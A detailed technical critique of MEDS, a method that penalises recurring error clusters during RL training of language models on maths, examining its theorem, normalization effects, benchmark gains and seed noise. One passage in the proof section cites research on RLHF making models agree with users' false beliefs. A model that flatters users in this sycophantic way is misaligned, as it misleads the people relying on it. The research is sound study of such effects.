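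Liu and colleagues take the example as evidence that the signature reflects the structure of the reasoning. That seems fair for cluster A, where both responses make the same wrong assumption and get stuck on the same equation. Cluster B is harder to explain because its responses take different approaches. B1 begins with the assumption that defines cluster A. B2 ends up with a different, nearly correct approach and writes a program that would return the right answer, 1344, but the policy never ran the program and wrote down 1342 as its output. B3 uses a third approach. The example shows that the signature can separate responses that give the same answer, but it is weaker evidence that a cluster corresponds to one mistake. It is also a single problem, which Liu and colleagues selected.

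B2's method was sound but its result was invented, which makes it unclear what the penalty should target. The network's scores at the answer token place B2 near B1 and B3, so it gets the same penalty as they do, and that penalty applies to the whole response, including the part that was right.

### What the description leaves open

Liu and colleagues define the memory as holding the signatures of all responses sampled so far, with a penalty formula that applies to any response, but in their experimental setup the memory holds only the signatures of incorrect responses. The README of the *MEDS* code repository clarifies which responses are penalized, but not which are stored. The penalty setting has the options "wrong", "right", "both" and "none", and the default is "wrong", so a correct answer keeps its full reward unless the user changes the setting.

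That setting determines which responses are penalized, but not which ones count towards the size of a cluster. The README refers to clustering "similar error patterns", which fits a memory that holds only wrong answers. That design is also more sensible. If the memory also held correct answers, a response like B2 could land in a cluster with successful solutions that used the same method. Four such solutions would raise cluster B from three members to seven and B2's penalty from 0.139 to 0.2. The penalty for near misses would then grow as the policy got better at the problem.

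The second gap is that neither the paper nor the README gives a rule for penalizing noise points. The paper writes the memory as a set of clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ plus $C_{\text{noise}}$, and penalizes each response by the size of its cluster. Read literally, this treats the noise points as one more cluster, and an implementation that counted labels would do the same, since noise has its own label. But noise points are errors that resemble nothing else in the memory, so penalizing them by their number would defeat the purpose of penalizing repeats. The natural reading is that they receive no penalty.

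Penalizing noise answers can reverse the direction of training. In the all-wrong group above, the four noise answers had an advantage of +1.55 without a penalty. If the noise set had seven or more members and the program penalized it like a cluster, their advantage would be −0.58. With such permissive clustering settings, noise may be rare once the memory has filled up. It is more likely early on, when the memory for a problem holds only a few errors, and when a single error dominates and HDBSCAN cannot split the errors into separate clusters.

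A third uncertainty is whether the penalty affects all-wrong groups, where it could matter most. DAPO normally discards these groups. Liu and colleagues mention the clipping thresholds and missing KL term in their version of DAPO, but not this filter. If the program filters groups by correctness, MEDS never penalizes errors on a problem that the policy fails in all 16 attempts, and can only redistribute probability on problems that the policy sometimes solves. If the program filters by the reward after the penalty, or not at all, an all-wrong group with unequal penalties stays in the batch, and its less familiar errors become more likely.

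## What does the proof that penalising repeats helps establish?

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Start from one policy and update it twice, once with the ordinary reward $r(x,y)$ and once with the penalized reward $r(x,y)-\lambda c(y)$, where $c(y)$ grows with the number of times the error has occurred. Call the resulting policies $q_1$ and $q_2$. If $J(q)$ is the expected task reward under $q$, with no penalty deducted, the theorem is that

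$$J(q_2) \ge J(q_1).$$

The penalty therefore never makes the policy worse at the original task. The proof works once its main assumption is weakened slightly, but it applies to an idealized update. In that setting the memory is unnecessary, because applying the maximum penalty to every error, regardless of history, would raise $J$ further.

### The proof

The update is the KL-regularised one described earlier, with $\beta$ written as $1/\eta$, so a large $\eta$ allows a large move from the reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$. If $\mu$ is either the ordinary or the penalized reward, the solution for each prompt is

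$$q_\mu(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta\mu(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any $q$, the objective equals $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(q, q_\mu)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $q = q_\mu$.

The two policies $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ only by the factor that the penalty contributes, $w(y) = e^{-\eta\lambda c(y)}$. This factor is 1 for a response with no penalty and falls towards 0 as the count rises. So

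$$q_2(y) = \frac{q_1(y)\,w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]}.$$

Averaging the task reward under both policies and subtracting gives

$$J(q_2) - J(q_1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[r w]}{\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]} - \mathbb{E}_{q_1}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{q_1}(r, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the penalty helps whenever reward and $w$ have a positive covariance.

The last step shows that the covariance cannot be negative. Let $\bar r(k)$ be the average reward of responses with count $k$, and suppose it never rises with $k$. Since $w$ also falls with $k$, the product $(\bar r(k)-\bar r(k'))(w(k)-w(k'))$ is never negative for any two counts $k$ and $k'$. When the two counts are drawn independently, the average of this product is twice the covariance. This is a version of Chebyshev's sum inequality. Averaging over prompts completes the proof.

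The covariance formula applies to any fixed property of a model's outputs, not just errors, and doesn't require a penalty. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive this general form in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and identify it as the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The covariance closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same closed-form update and covariance to explain how training can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Because the formula applies to both good and bad changes, the theorem depends on the assumption that makes the covariance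 positive.

### The assumption

The assumption as printed, that $c(y_1) \ge c(y_2)$ implies $r(y_1) \le r(y_2)$, is too strong because it forces responses with the same count to have equal rewards. A right answer and a wrong answer that has never come up before both have a count of zero, but the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The assumption therefore fails on any problem where the policy might either succeed or make a new mistake.

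The proof needs only the weaker condition that $\bar r(k)$ never rises with $k$. Liu and colleagues call the two conditions equivalent, but the weaker one can hold when the printed one fails. With rewards of 0 and 1, the weaker condition holds whenever the program penalises only genuine errors, because the average reward is then between 0 and 1 at count zero and exactly 0 at every higher count. With its default setting, the *MEDS* code satisfies this condition as long as the checker is right, regardless of the logarithm and the cap.

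In this case a simpler proof is available. Since $w$ is 1 for every right answer, $\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[rw]$ is just $J(q_1)$, and

$$J(q_2) = \frac{J(q_1)}{\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]}.$$

No value of $w$ exceeds 1, so the average cannot either, and $J$ cannot fall. Each value of $w$ is also at least $e^{-\eta b}$, where $b$ is the largest possible penalty, so the penalty can multiply the chance of a right answer by at most $e^{\eta b}$. With $\eta b = 1.5$, that factor is about 4.5, which would raise a chance of one in a million to less than five in a million.

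### An example with four answers

Liu and colleagues give no numerical example, so this one uses invented numbers. Suppose the policy $q_1$ can give one right answer and three wrong ones, A, B and C. The memory holds three copies of A, one of B and none of C, and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5. The factor $w$ is then $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$ for A, $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ for B, and 1 for C and the right answer. The last column shows the result if the program penalises every error as though the memory held three copies of it.

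| Answer | Copies in memory | No penalty | Penalty by count | Same penalty for every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.100 | 0.230 | 0.332 |
| A | 3 | 0.600 | 0.307 | 0.445 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.185 |
| C | 0 | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.037 |

With the penalty by count, the average of $w$ is 0.436, so the right answer grows by a factor of $1/0.436$, or about 2.3. Error C grows by the same factor because the update treats all unpenalized answers alike. B, with its lighter penalty, also grows and overtakes A as the most common answer.

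The example also shows why the program must not penalise right answers. If the checker had wrongly rejected the right answer three times, that answer would carry the same penalty as A, and its probability would fall from 0.100 to 0.062.

### A uniform penalty does better

The order of the penalties doesn't matter for the theorem. Suppose the program got the counts backwards and penalised C for three copies, B for one and A for none. The right answer would still rise from 0.100 to 0.116. Any penalty on errors, even a random one, satisfies the theorem's condition.

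The last column of the table shows a uniform penalty. Liu and colleagues do not compare this with their graded penalty in their theoretical analysis, but its effect follows from their formula. The chance of a right answer after the update is $J(q_1)/\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]$, and raising the penalty on any error lowers $\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[w]$. If the penalty has an upper limit, the chance of a right answer is therefore highest when every error receives the maximum penalty. In the example, that chance is 0.332, compared with 0.230 under the graded penalty.

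A uniform penalty requires no memory. If every wrong answer loses an amount $b$, the penalized reward is $(1+b)r - b$. The constant $-b$ cancels when the update normalizes the probabilities, so the penalty has the same effect as multiplying $\eta$ by $1+b$. A developer could therefore get the same improvement by letting the policy move further from its reference.

The graded penalty does cut A's share of the wrong answers from 67 to 40 per cent, which a uniform penalty leaves unchanged. But a wider variety of errors has no value in this model. On a single problem, pass@k depends only on $J$, so it also favours the uniform penalty.

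### What the idealized update omits

Any advantage of grading must therefore come from features of real training that the theorem leaves out. One difference is the update. MEDS trains without a KL term, so its runs have no $\eta$. The GRPO runs that Liu and colleagues use for comparison have a KL coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to $\eta = 1000$. At that value, the closed form would multiply the odds of a right answer by $e^{1000}$, making success practically certain with or without the penalty.

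The theorem is more informative as a model of one small step from the current policy. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) compares shaped and unshaped updates in this way and calls this a standard local idealisation of PPO. It claims an improvement only to leading order and only when both updates start from the same policy. When the program penalises only errors, the idealised result extends to many steps, because each step multiplies the probabilities by new factors and the penalties on errors add up. A uniform penalty at the limit is still best for the same reason. This result is weaker than a regret bound, which would limit the reward lost over a whole run, and it doesn't show that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

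Ordinary gradient steps behave differently. Take the table of softmax scores from the earlier discussion of the gradient, with policy $\pi$ and expected task reward $J$. For a small learning rate $\delta$, the penalty changes the task reward by

$$-\delta\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\bigl(r(y)-J\bigr)\bigl(c(y)-\mathbb{E}[c]\bigr).$$

In the four-answer example, this comes to $0.046\,\delta\lambda$ for the graded penalty and $0.037\,\delta\lambda$ for the uniform one, so the graded penalty now does better. The squared probabilities give most of the weight to A, the most common error, and A's penalty exceeds the average by more when B and C are penalised less.

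Grading can also do harm under the same formula. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01, A has 0.40 with three copies in memory, and B has 0.59 with none. B could be an error that has only recently become common, or one that the clustering left as noise. The penalty then changes the task reward by $-0.0012\,\delta\lambda$, even though the program penalises only a real error. In the theorem's update, B and the right answer would grow by the same factor. A gradient step instead raises B's score far more, because B is already common, and B takes probability from the right answer as well as from A. A uniform penalty cannot cause this, since it only makes the ordinary gradient larger. These calculations, which are not in Liu and colleagues' paper, show that the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to gradient training.

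Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, describe a similar problem at the level of single tokens. Penalizing a wrong token that is not the policy's top choice raises the top choice's probability the most, so heavier penalties on all wrong tokens can concentrate the policy further. Peng and colleagues instead increase the penalty only when the sampled token is the top choice. This is an argument for grading penalties, though their rule uses the current probabilities and needs no memory. Their method also spreads the credit for right answers over several tokens, so its test results don't isolate the effect of the graded penalty.

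Another result suggests penalising new errors too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an output with a middling reward can delay learning arbitrarily long if it starts out much more likely than the best output. In one experiment, the best output earned 1, a middling one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy first put nearly all its probability on the middling output and then stalled. When the middling output also earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt.

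A new error can become a middling output under a recurrence penalty. It earns 0, which is above average if the penalties on other errors have pushed the average reward below zero. With MEDS's cap of 0.2, this can happen only on problems that the policy solves less than about one time in six, which means at most two right answers in a group of 16 rollouts. With the cap of 0.04 used for Qwen3-8B, it can happen only in groups with no right answer. The risk is therefore limited to hard problems, where a new approach would also be most useful.

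### Small samples and shared parameters

The theorem assumes that the update accounts for every possible response, but in training it uses only the sampled rollouts. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses one gradient step computed from a limited sample of tokens. In its model, lowering the scores of the sampled wrong tokens always makes the right ones more likely, and the gain is larger when a few wrong tokens hold most of the probability. Tokens missing from the sample can add to this gain or reduce it. If the sample is mostly wrong, the update raises the scores of all the missing tokens, which does harm when a likely wrong token is among them. This effect shrinks as the sample grows.

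Sixteen rollouts give only a rough idea of which errors are common. A memory of several passes could give a better one, provided the policy has not changed too much in the meantime. *BroRL* instead raises the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512, and doesn't test whether a memory would help.

Shared parameters affect right answers more directly. In the theorem, a penalty on one response can only free up probability for the others, but responses in a network share features, and Shang and colleagues show that updating one response also moves the scores of similar ones. Penalizing a near miss such as response B2 could therefore make the policy less likely to use B2's nearly correct method, and so less likely to reach 1344. A uniform penalty would also fall on B2. A graded penalty could protect near misses if they were rare, but B2 was in the larger cluster.

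### Group normalization

GRPO's normalization reverses the ranking of the two penalties. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the group's advantages unchanged. A uniform penalty does this by turning $r$ into $(1+b)r - b$. The uniform penalty, which works best in the theorem's model, therefore has no effect in GRPO. A graded penalty has an effect because it changes the spacing between the wrong answers' rewards.

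In the theorem, a smaller $\lambda$ also means a smaller change. With normalization, this may not hold, as in the all-wrong groups described earlier. *ViRA* shows that in a group of 12 rollouts with otherwise equal rewards, a single rollout with any extra penalty, however small, gets an advantage of −3.32. A wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a similar effect in language-model agents trained with extra reward for accurate predictions. The shaping weight was on the order of 0.1, but some advantages had magnitudes between 5 and 9. The agents trained with this reward collapsed, while the baselines never did.

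Liu and colleagues ran a control experiment that comes close to a uniform penalty. They put all of a problem's errors into one cluster, so that every wrong answer in a group would lose the same amount. With GRPO's normalization, this run should match plain DAPO except for random variation. Its average pass@1 was 55.1, compared with 55.6 for DAPO, so a gap of about half a point between two runs may be due to chance.

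## Did the method improve trained models, and what produced the gain?

MEDS scored higher on average than DAPO on all three models that Liu and colleagues trained. On one model, the gain is small enough to be due to chance. On another, it is probably too large for that, but the penalty there was so weak that it is hard to see how it produced the gain.

### The scores

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B on the 17,000 problems released with DAPO, plus the harder levels of MATH. They compared MEDS with GRPO, DAPO and a version of GRPO that adds an entropy term to the advantage. The tests were AIME24 (30 competition problems), AMC23 (40), MATH500 (500), Minerva (272) and OlympiadBench (675), with 128 sampled answers per problem. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the scores in per cent were:

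| Training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | pass@128 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@1 | pass@128 | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.36 | 75.42 | 14.60 | 75.70 | 53.89 | 75.61 |
| GRPO | 45.63 | 74.19 | 51.93 | 81.43 | 50.38 | 77.98 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 44.08 | 73.77 | 53.63 | 80.32 | 54.79 | 77.59 |
| DAPO | 46.60 | 80.29 | 55.61 | 82.85 | 63.11 | 80.24 |
| MEDS | 52.49 | 81.76 | 56.47 | 84.00 | 66.72 | 84.61 |
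| MEDS minus DAPO | +5.89 | +1.47 | +0.86 | +1.15 | +3.61 | +4.37 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.13 points in pass@1 and 4.37 in pass@128, but the two figures use different baselines. The pass@128 gain is over DAPO on Qwen3-8B. The pass@1 gain is over the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which had the best pass@1 of the alternatives because the other three training methods all lowered it.

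MEDS's 5.89-point gain over DAPO on that model therefore comes partly from avoiding damage. On AIME24, DAPO cut the model's pass@1 from 22.6 to 13.5, while MEDS left it at 23.7, about one point above where it started. Liu and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training hurt the model, so the gain may be due as much to a problem with the baseline as to the memory.

MEDS beat DAPO on pass@1 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On pass@128 it won ten, tied three and lost two. The five scores for each model come from the same training run, so there are only three independent comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, MEDS would come out ahead in all three one time in eight.

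### Which problems carry the gain

Under pass@128, a problem counts as solved if any of its 128 answers is correct. Solving one more AIME24 problem therefore raises the score on that benchmark by 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MEDS solved two more AIME24 problems than DAPO. Those two problems add 1.33 points to the five-benchmark average, more than the whole gain of 1.15. DAPO averaged slightly higher on the other four benchmarks, at 86.1 against 85.8. For pass@1, 0.74 of the 0.86-point gain comes from AIME24 and AMC23, which contain only 70 of the 1,517 problems. Weighting every problem equally reduces the pass@1 gain to 0.40 points.

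The README of the *MEDS* repository lists AIME 2024 as the validation set. If the team used validation scores to choose which checkpoint to report, the AIME 2024 results are not a true held-out test. If they chose the DAPO checkpoint the same way, this could inflate both scores without favouring either method.

Qwen3-8B's gains, by contrast, come mostly from the larger benchmarks, where solving a few problems by luck affects the score much less. On OlympiadBench, pass@128 rose from 70.8 under DAPO to 82.7 under MEDS, or 80 more problems solved. That increase accounts for more than half of the average gain. Pass@1 there rose by 8.4 points.

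However, the 8B model's DAPO score on OlympiadBench looks oddly low. Qwen3-1.7B, about a fifth of the size, scored 77.0 there after the same kind of training. It also outscored the 8B model on Minerva, 69.5 to 65.4. Something may have limited the 8B model's performance.

One possible explanation is the length limit. Training cut off both Qwen3 models' responses at 7,168 tokens, which affects a model more if it writes longer solutions. If MEDS happened to shorten the 8B model's answers, more of them would finish within the limit, and the score would rise even if the reasoning was no more varied. The penalty itself might cause this shortening. A response that is cut off has no final answer, so MEDS has no answer token to read, and the paper does not explain how the program handles this case. If the program gave all such responses the same placeholder signature, they would form a large cluster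 and receive the maximum penalty. This is speculation, but comparing response lengths for the two runs would be a good test of it. The evaluation limit is also unclear, since the paper says it matched training but the README gives 8,192.

### What normalization leaves of the penalty

To see what the penalty could have contributed, it helps to work out how much of it survives GRPO's normalization, which DAPO shares.

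As shown earlier, an equal penalty on every wrong answer in a group cancels out. MEDS and DAPO therefore train identically on a group once all its errors belong to clusters large enough to reach the penalty cap.

In an all-wrong group, the effect depends on how many of the answers lose reward. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ wrong answers lose an amount $p$ and the others lose nothing. The mean reward is $-kp/n$ and the standard deviation is $p\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. Dividing cancels $p$, so

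$$A_{\text{penalized}} = -\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{unpenalized}} = +\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}.$$

If all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong and 12 of them lose 0.2 for familiar errors, those 12 get an advantage of −0.58 and the other four get +1.73. Plain GRPO assigns the same advantages to a group with twelve wrong answers and four right ones, so the update reinforces four unfamiliar errors as strongly as it would four correct solutions. A single unfamiliar error among 15 familiar ones gets an advantage of +3.87.

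In a mixed group, the size of the penalty does matter. Take four right answers, eight errors from a capped cluster and four new errors that escape the penalty:

| Penalty on the familiar errors | Right answers | Familiar errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.04 (cap for Qwen3-8B) | 1.73 | −0.61 | −0.52 |
| 0.20 (cap for the other two models) | 1.71 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

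These figures are based on rewards of 1 and 0. *DAPO* uses 1 and −1, which doubles the gap between correct and incorrect answers and roughly halves the effect of the penalty. If MEDS kept that reward, a penalty at the 0.04 cap would separate familiar errors from new ones by less than 0.05.

So the effect of MEDS depends heavily on whether all-wrong groups stay in training. The filter published in *DAPO* would remove them despite the penalty, because it filters by correctness. But MEDS runs on verl, an open-source training framework, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) for DAPO makes the filter optional and lets the user choose which metric it compares, such as accuracy or final reward. The DAPO objective that Liu and colleagues print omits the filter, and their README lists no setting for it.

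The timing of the second pass through the data weakly suggests that some filter was on. At 512 problems per step, a pass through at least 17,000 problems should take 33 steps or more, but according to the paper, the second pass started at about step 20. A program that discards many groups would get through the data faster, because it has to draw extra problems to fill each batch. However, "about step 20" is imprecise, and the timing doesn't show which quantity the filter compared.

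If the filter was based on accuracy, the gain on Qwen3-8B is hard to explain. The penalty would have acted only in mixed groups, where a cap of 0.04 barely changes anything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a cap five times as high, but its pass@1 improved only about a quarter as much. The penalty may still have produced the gain, since small changes can add up over many updates and the two models differ in other ways. But the gain would be much easier to explain if all-wrong groups stayed in the batch, because a cap of 0.04 works as well as any other in those groups.

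In that case, the MEDS run would also have trained on groups that the DAPO run discarded, which is a second difference between the two runs. The choice of groups can affect scores by itself. In *DAPO*, adding the filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 42 to 50. verl lists reproduction runs that reached 52 with the filter and 50 without it.

### The control run as a measure of noise

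Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four other ways of forming clusters. The first uses the answer token's scores from all 28 layers, the second uses the differences between neighbouring layers across all 28, and the third uses those differences across the last 14. The fourth, the control mentioned earlier, puts all errors into one cluster.

| Version | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
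|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no penalty | 55.61 | 82.85 |
| One cluster for all errors | 55.14 | 82.60 |
| Differences, 28 layers | 55.78 | 82.28 |
| Differences, last 14 layers | 55.52 | 83.38 |
| Scores, 28 layers | 56.17 | 82.17 |
| Scores, last 14 layers (MEDS) | 56.47 | 84.00 |

The run in the second row is in effect a repeat of DAPO, because equal penalties cancel. (The match would be approximate if the runs also deducted reward for overlong answers.) The paper instead presents this run as a method that ignores the information in the logits, and treats its drop below DAPO as evidence that the information matters. The two runs differ by 0.47 points, and MEDS's gain of 0.86 on this model is less than twice that difference.

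Scores on individual benchmarks differed much more. The one-cluster run was 2.6 points below DAPO on AIME24 pass@1 and 4.1 points (11 problems) below it on Minerva pass@128.

A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of the noise, and the usual gap between runs could easily be double or half the one observed. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Other teams have measured how much scores vary, and it helps to separate two sources of variation.

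The first is luck in sampling the test answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the worst variation on AIME24 and AMC23. Averaging 128 answers per problem, as Liu and colleagues do in their main results, removes most of this variation, leaving a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points on AIME24.

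The ablation may be noisier. For both versions that use differences, the pass@1 scores on the three larger benchmarks correspond to whole numbers of correctly solved problems. On Minerva, for example, 43.38 per cent is 118 out of 272. One answer per problem would produce this pattern, but an average over 128 answers rarely would, and the DAPO and MEDS rows do not show it. With one answer per problem, random sampling alone could give the Minerva score a standard deviation of up to 3 points, so some of the differences between rows may come from random variation in testing rather than from training.

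The second source is the training run itself, and extra test samples do nothing to reduce it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed used in training and found that scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implies. The size of the effect differs a good deal between set-ups:

- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which tests its models on the same kind of competition maths, reports a variation of 0.3 points over three training runs.
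- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to write code and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points over three seeds. For 32-billion-parameter models they were at most 0.5.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent three times with nearly the same settings, and the averages spread over 1.6 to 2.0 points.

The difference between two runs includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of one run. If one run's standard deviation is 0.3 points, MEDS's gain of 0.86 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be about two standard deviations of the difference. If it is 0.7 to 1.0 points, the gain would be about one or less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists even a two-point accuracy gain among the claims a single seed cannot support. The 3.61-point gain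 on Qwen3-8B is much larger than the noise most of these estimates imply, but it may still reflect a DAPO run that went badly, beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Yang and colleagues trained each agent with three seeds and found standard deviations in average success ranging from 0.2 points for one method to 12.1 for another.

MEDS was also the best of several versions, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The six pass@1 averages in the table have a standard deviation of 0.48, and MEDS is about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. Six runs of the same method would often produce a best score that far above their mean.

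Liu and colleagues write that every version using cluster information beat DAPO, but in their table the version using differences over 14 layers scored lower than DAPO on pass@1, and both 28-layer versions scored lower on pass@128. They also write that better clustering went with better results. That roughly holds for pass@1 but not for pass@128, where the run with no cluster information came third of the five penalized versions.

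Putting all errors into one cluster removes both the cluster information and the penalty, so the ablation can't separate their effects. The most useful control, which is missing, would keep the penalties unequal but assign them at random among the wrong answers in each group. If that run matched MEDS, the benefit would come from treating errors unequally, regardless of which errors were penalized more. Yang and colleagues ran a similar control for their own method. They did not include MEDS among their baselines, although they describe it as their closest precursor.

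PEARL's experiments offer some support for the choice of layers. On the standard tasks of AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, the success rate was 57.7 per cent when clustering used scores from the later half of the layers and 49.8 per cent when it used all layers. Each figure comes from one run, but repeated runs of the full method varied by only about 0.7 points. PEARL's signature describes one decision in a long episode, so the result may not apply to maths answers. In the MEDS ablation, the same choice changed pass@1 by 0.3 points.

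### How well the clusters match kinds of error

The penalty can discourage repeated mistakes only if the clusters correspond to mistakes. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew 800 wrong responses and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to assign each to one of 11 categories, such as "miscounting error" or "unverified assumptions". The MEDS clusters and the category labels agreed on whether two responses belonged together for 61.2 per cent of pairs. The paper describes this as a substantial correlation.

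MEDS's score of 61.2 per cent is 6.4 points higher than a method could get by answering "different" for every pair, without looking at the responses. The one-cluster version calls every pair "same", so its score of 45.16 per cent is the share of pairs to which Claude gave the same label. The other 54.84 per cent had different labels, so always answering "different" would score 54.84 per cent.

Compared with always answering "different", each pair that the clustering labels "same" gains a point if the label is correct and loses one if it is wrong. In every 100 pairs, MEDS produced about six more correct "same" labels than incorrect ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be roughly 0.2, though the exact value depends on how often the clustering answers "same", which the paper doesn't give. The other three feature sets scored 52.5, 53.9 and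 54.7, all slightly worse than always answering "different".

The clusters thus contain only a little information about the type of error. A low score on this test does not show that the clusters are bad, however, because the labels are broad. If nearly half of all random pairs share a label, either one category holds well over half of the responses or a few large ones cover nearly all of them. Two responses can both have "errors in basic calculations" and go wrong at entirely different places. Separating them would be correct, but this test would count it as a disagreement.

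The test also seems to differ from what MEDS does in training. The 800 responses came from the entire dataset, so most random pairs would involve two different problems, whereas in training MEDS only compares answers to the same problem. That may be easier, because differences between problems no longer affect the signatures, or harder, because the errors are more alike. A better test would be to take pairs of wrong answers to the same problem and check whether they make the same mistake at the same step.

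### Did the answers become more varied?

Liu and colleagues plotted three measures of variety, and MEDS did better than DAPO on each. Variety generally fell during training with both methods, but more slowly with MEDS.

For the first measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how much the answers to a problem differed from one another on a scale from 1 to 5, at training steps from about 20 to 100, after the penalty had taken effect. Under the judge's instructions, a group of answers gets a 4 if they use clearly different methods or if some are right and others wrong. A policy that solves a problem half the time can therefore earn a high rating with a single method. Since MEDS and DAPO differ in accuracy, the ratings reflect accuracy as well as variety. In the printed prompt, the judge also sees both groups at once under fixed labels, and language models can favour one position over another. Swapping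 the order for half of the comparisons would balance out this bias.

The second measure was whether later answers used approaches that earlier ones lacked. The judge compared groups of answers written about one pass apart and gave 1 point for no new approach, 2 for one and 3 for two or more. This comes closer to testing what a long-term memory is for. But according to the prompt, each group holds at most three answers, while the policy writes 16 per problem on each pass. If the policy used an approach in a quarter of its earlier answers, a random three of the 16 would miss it about 39 per cent of the time, and the judge would count it as new if it appeared in the later group.

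The third measure needs no judge. It takes the covariance matrix of the stored logit signatures and divides its largest eigenvalue by the sum of them all:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the signatures vary along a single line. If they varied equally in all 14 directions, the ratio would be 1/14, or about 0.07. MEDS had lower ratios than DAPO later in training, so its errors were less concentrated in one direction. The ratio doesn't measure how far apart the errors are, so a tight ball of nearly identical errors could have as low a ratio as a wide one.

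MEDS bases its penalties on these same signatures, so the policy can lose less reward by spreading its errors out in this space. A lower ratio is some evidence that the penalty affected the network roughly as intended. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning changed, because the clusters only loosely match kinds of error.

None of the three measures counts repeated errors. Liu and colleagues do not report the share of wrong answers that fall into a cluster from an earlier pass. Comparing that share with the same figure for a DAPO run without the penalty would show directly whether old errors came back less often. The training program already produces nearly all the data needed for this, since at every step it assigns each wrong answer to a cluster and looks up the cluster's size.

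## Is it enough to count final answers?

On maths problems, counting final answers has stronger experimental support than MEDS's clustering of reasoning. Song and colleagues trained two models on two datasets with three random seeds each, and their best counting method beat GRPO at pass@1 in all four settings. But the gain was mostly in the accuracy of single answers. Counting also only works where answers are short enough to recur.

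### From a tally to a penalty

The memory is a table whose entry $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the policy has given answer $a$ to question $x$ since training began. The table stays small because each maths question gets few different answers. Even in large samples from the untrained models, Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average.

The training program converts each count into a bonus:

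$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

The square root comes from work on *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown, noisy payoffs. An average of $n$ noisy payoffs is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an option with few tries may look bad only through bad luck. The classic upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) sets out, picks the option with the highest value of

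$$\hat R_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\hat R_t(a)$ is the option's average payoff so far, $n_t(a)$ the number of times the learner has tried it, and $t$ the current step. The total reward lost to bad choices then grows only logarithmically with time.

Song and colleagues tested three versions. The plain version adds $b$ to the advantage. The second subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group, so an answer gains if it has been rarer than its companions. The third subtracts a constant:

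| Earlier copies of the answer | Plain bonus | Minus 0.5 | Minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 |

With a constant of 0.5, the bonus reaches zero at four copies and becomes a penalty from the fifth. Song and colleagues used 0.5 for the DAPO questions and 1 for the easier MATH questions, where the term is therefore never positive and only penalizes repeated answers. The program multiplies these values by 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, so no answer can lose more than 0.2. MEDS's penalty stops growing at seven copies, but this one still distinguishes common errors from very common ones.

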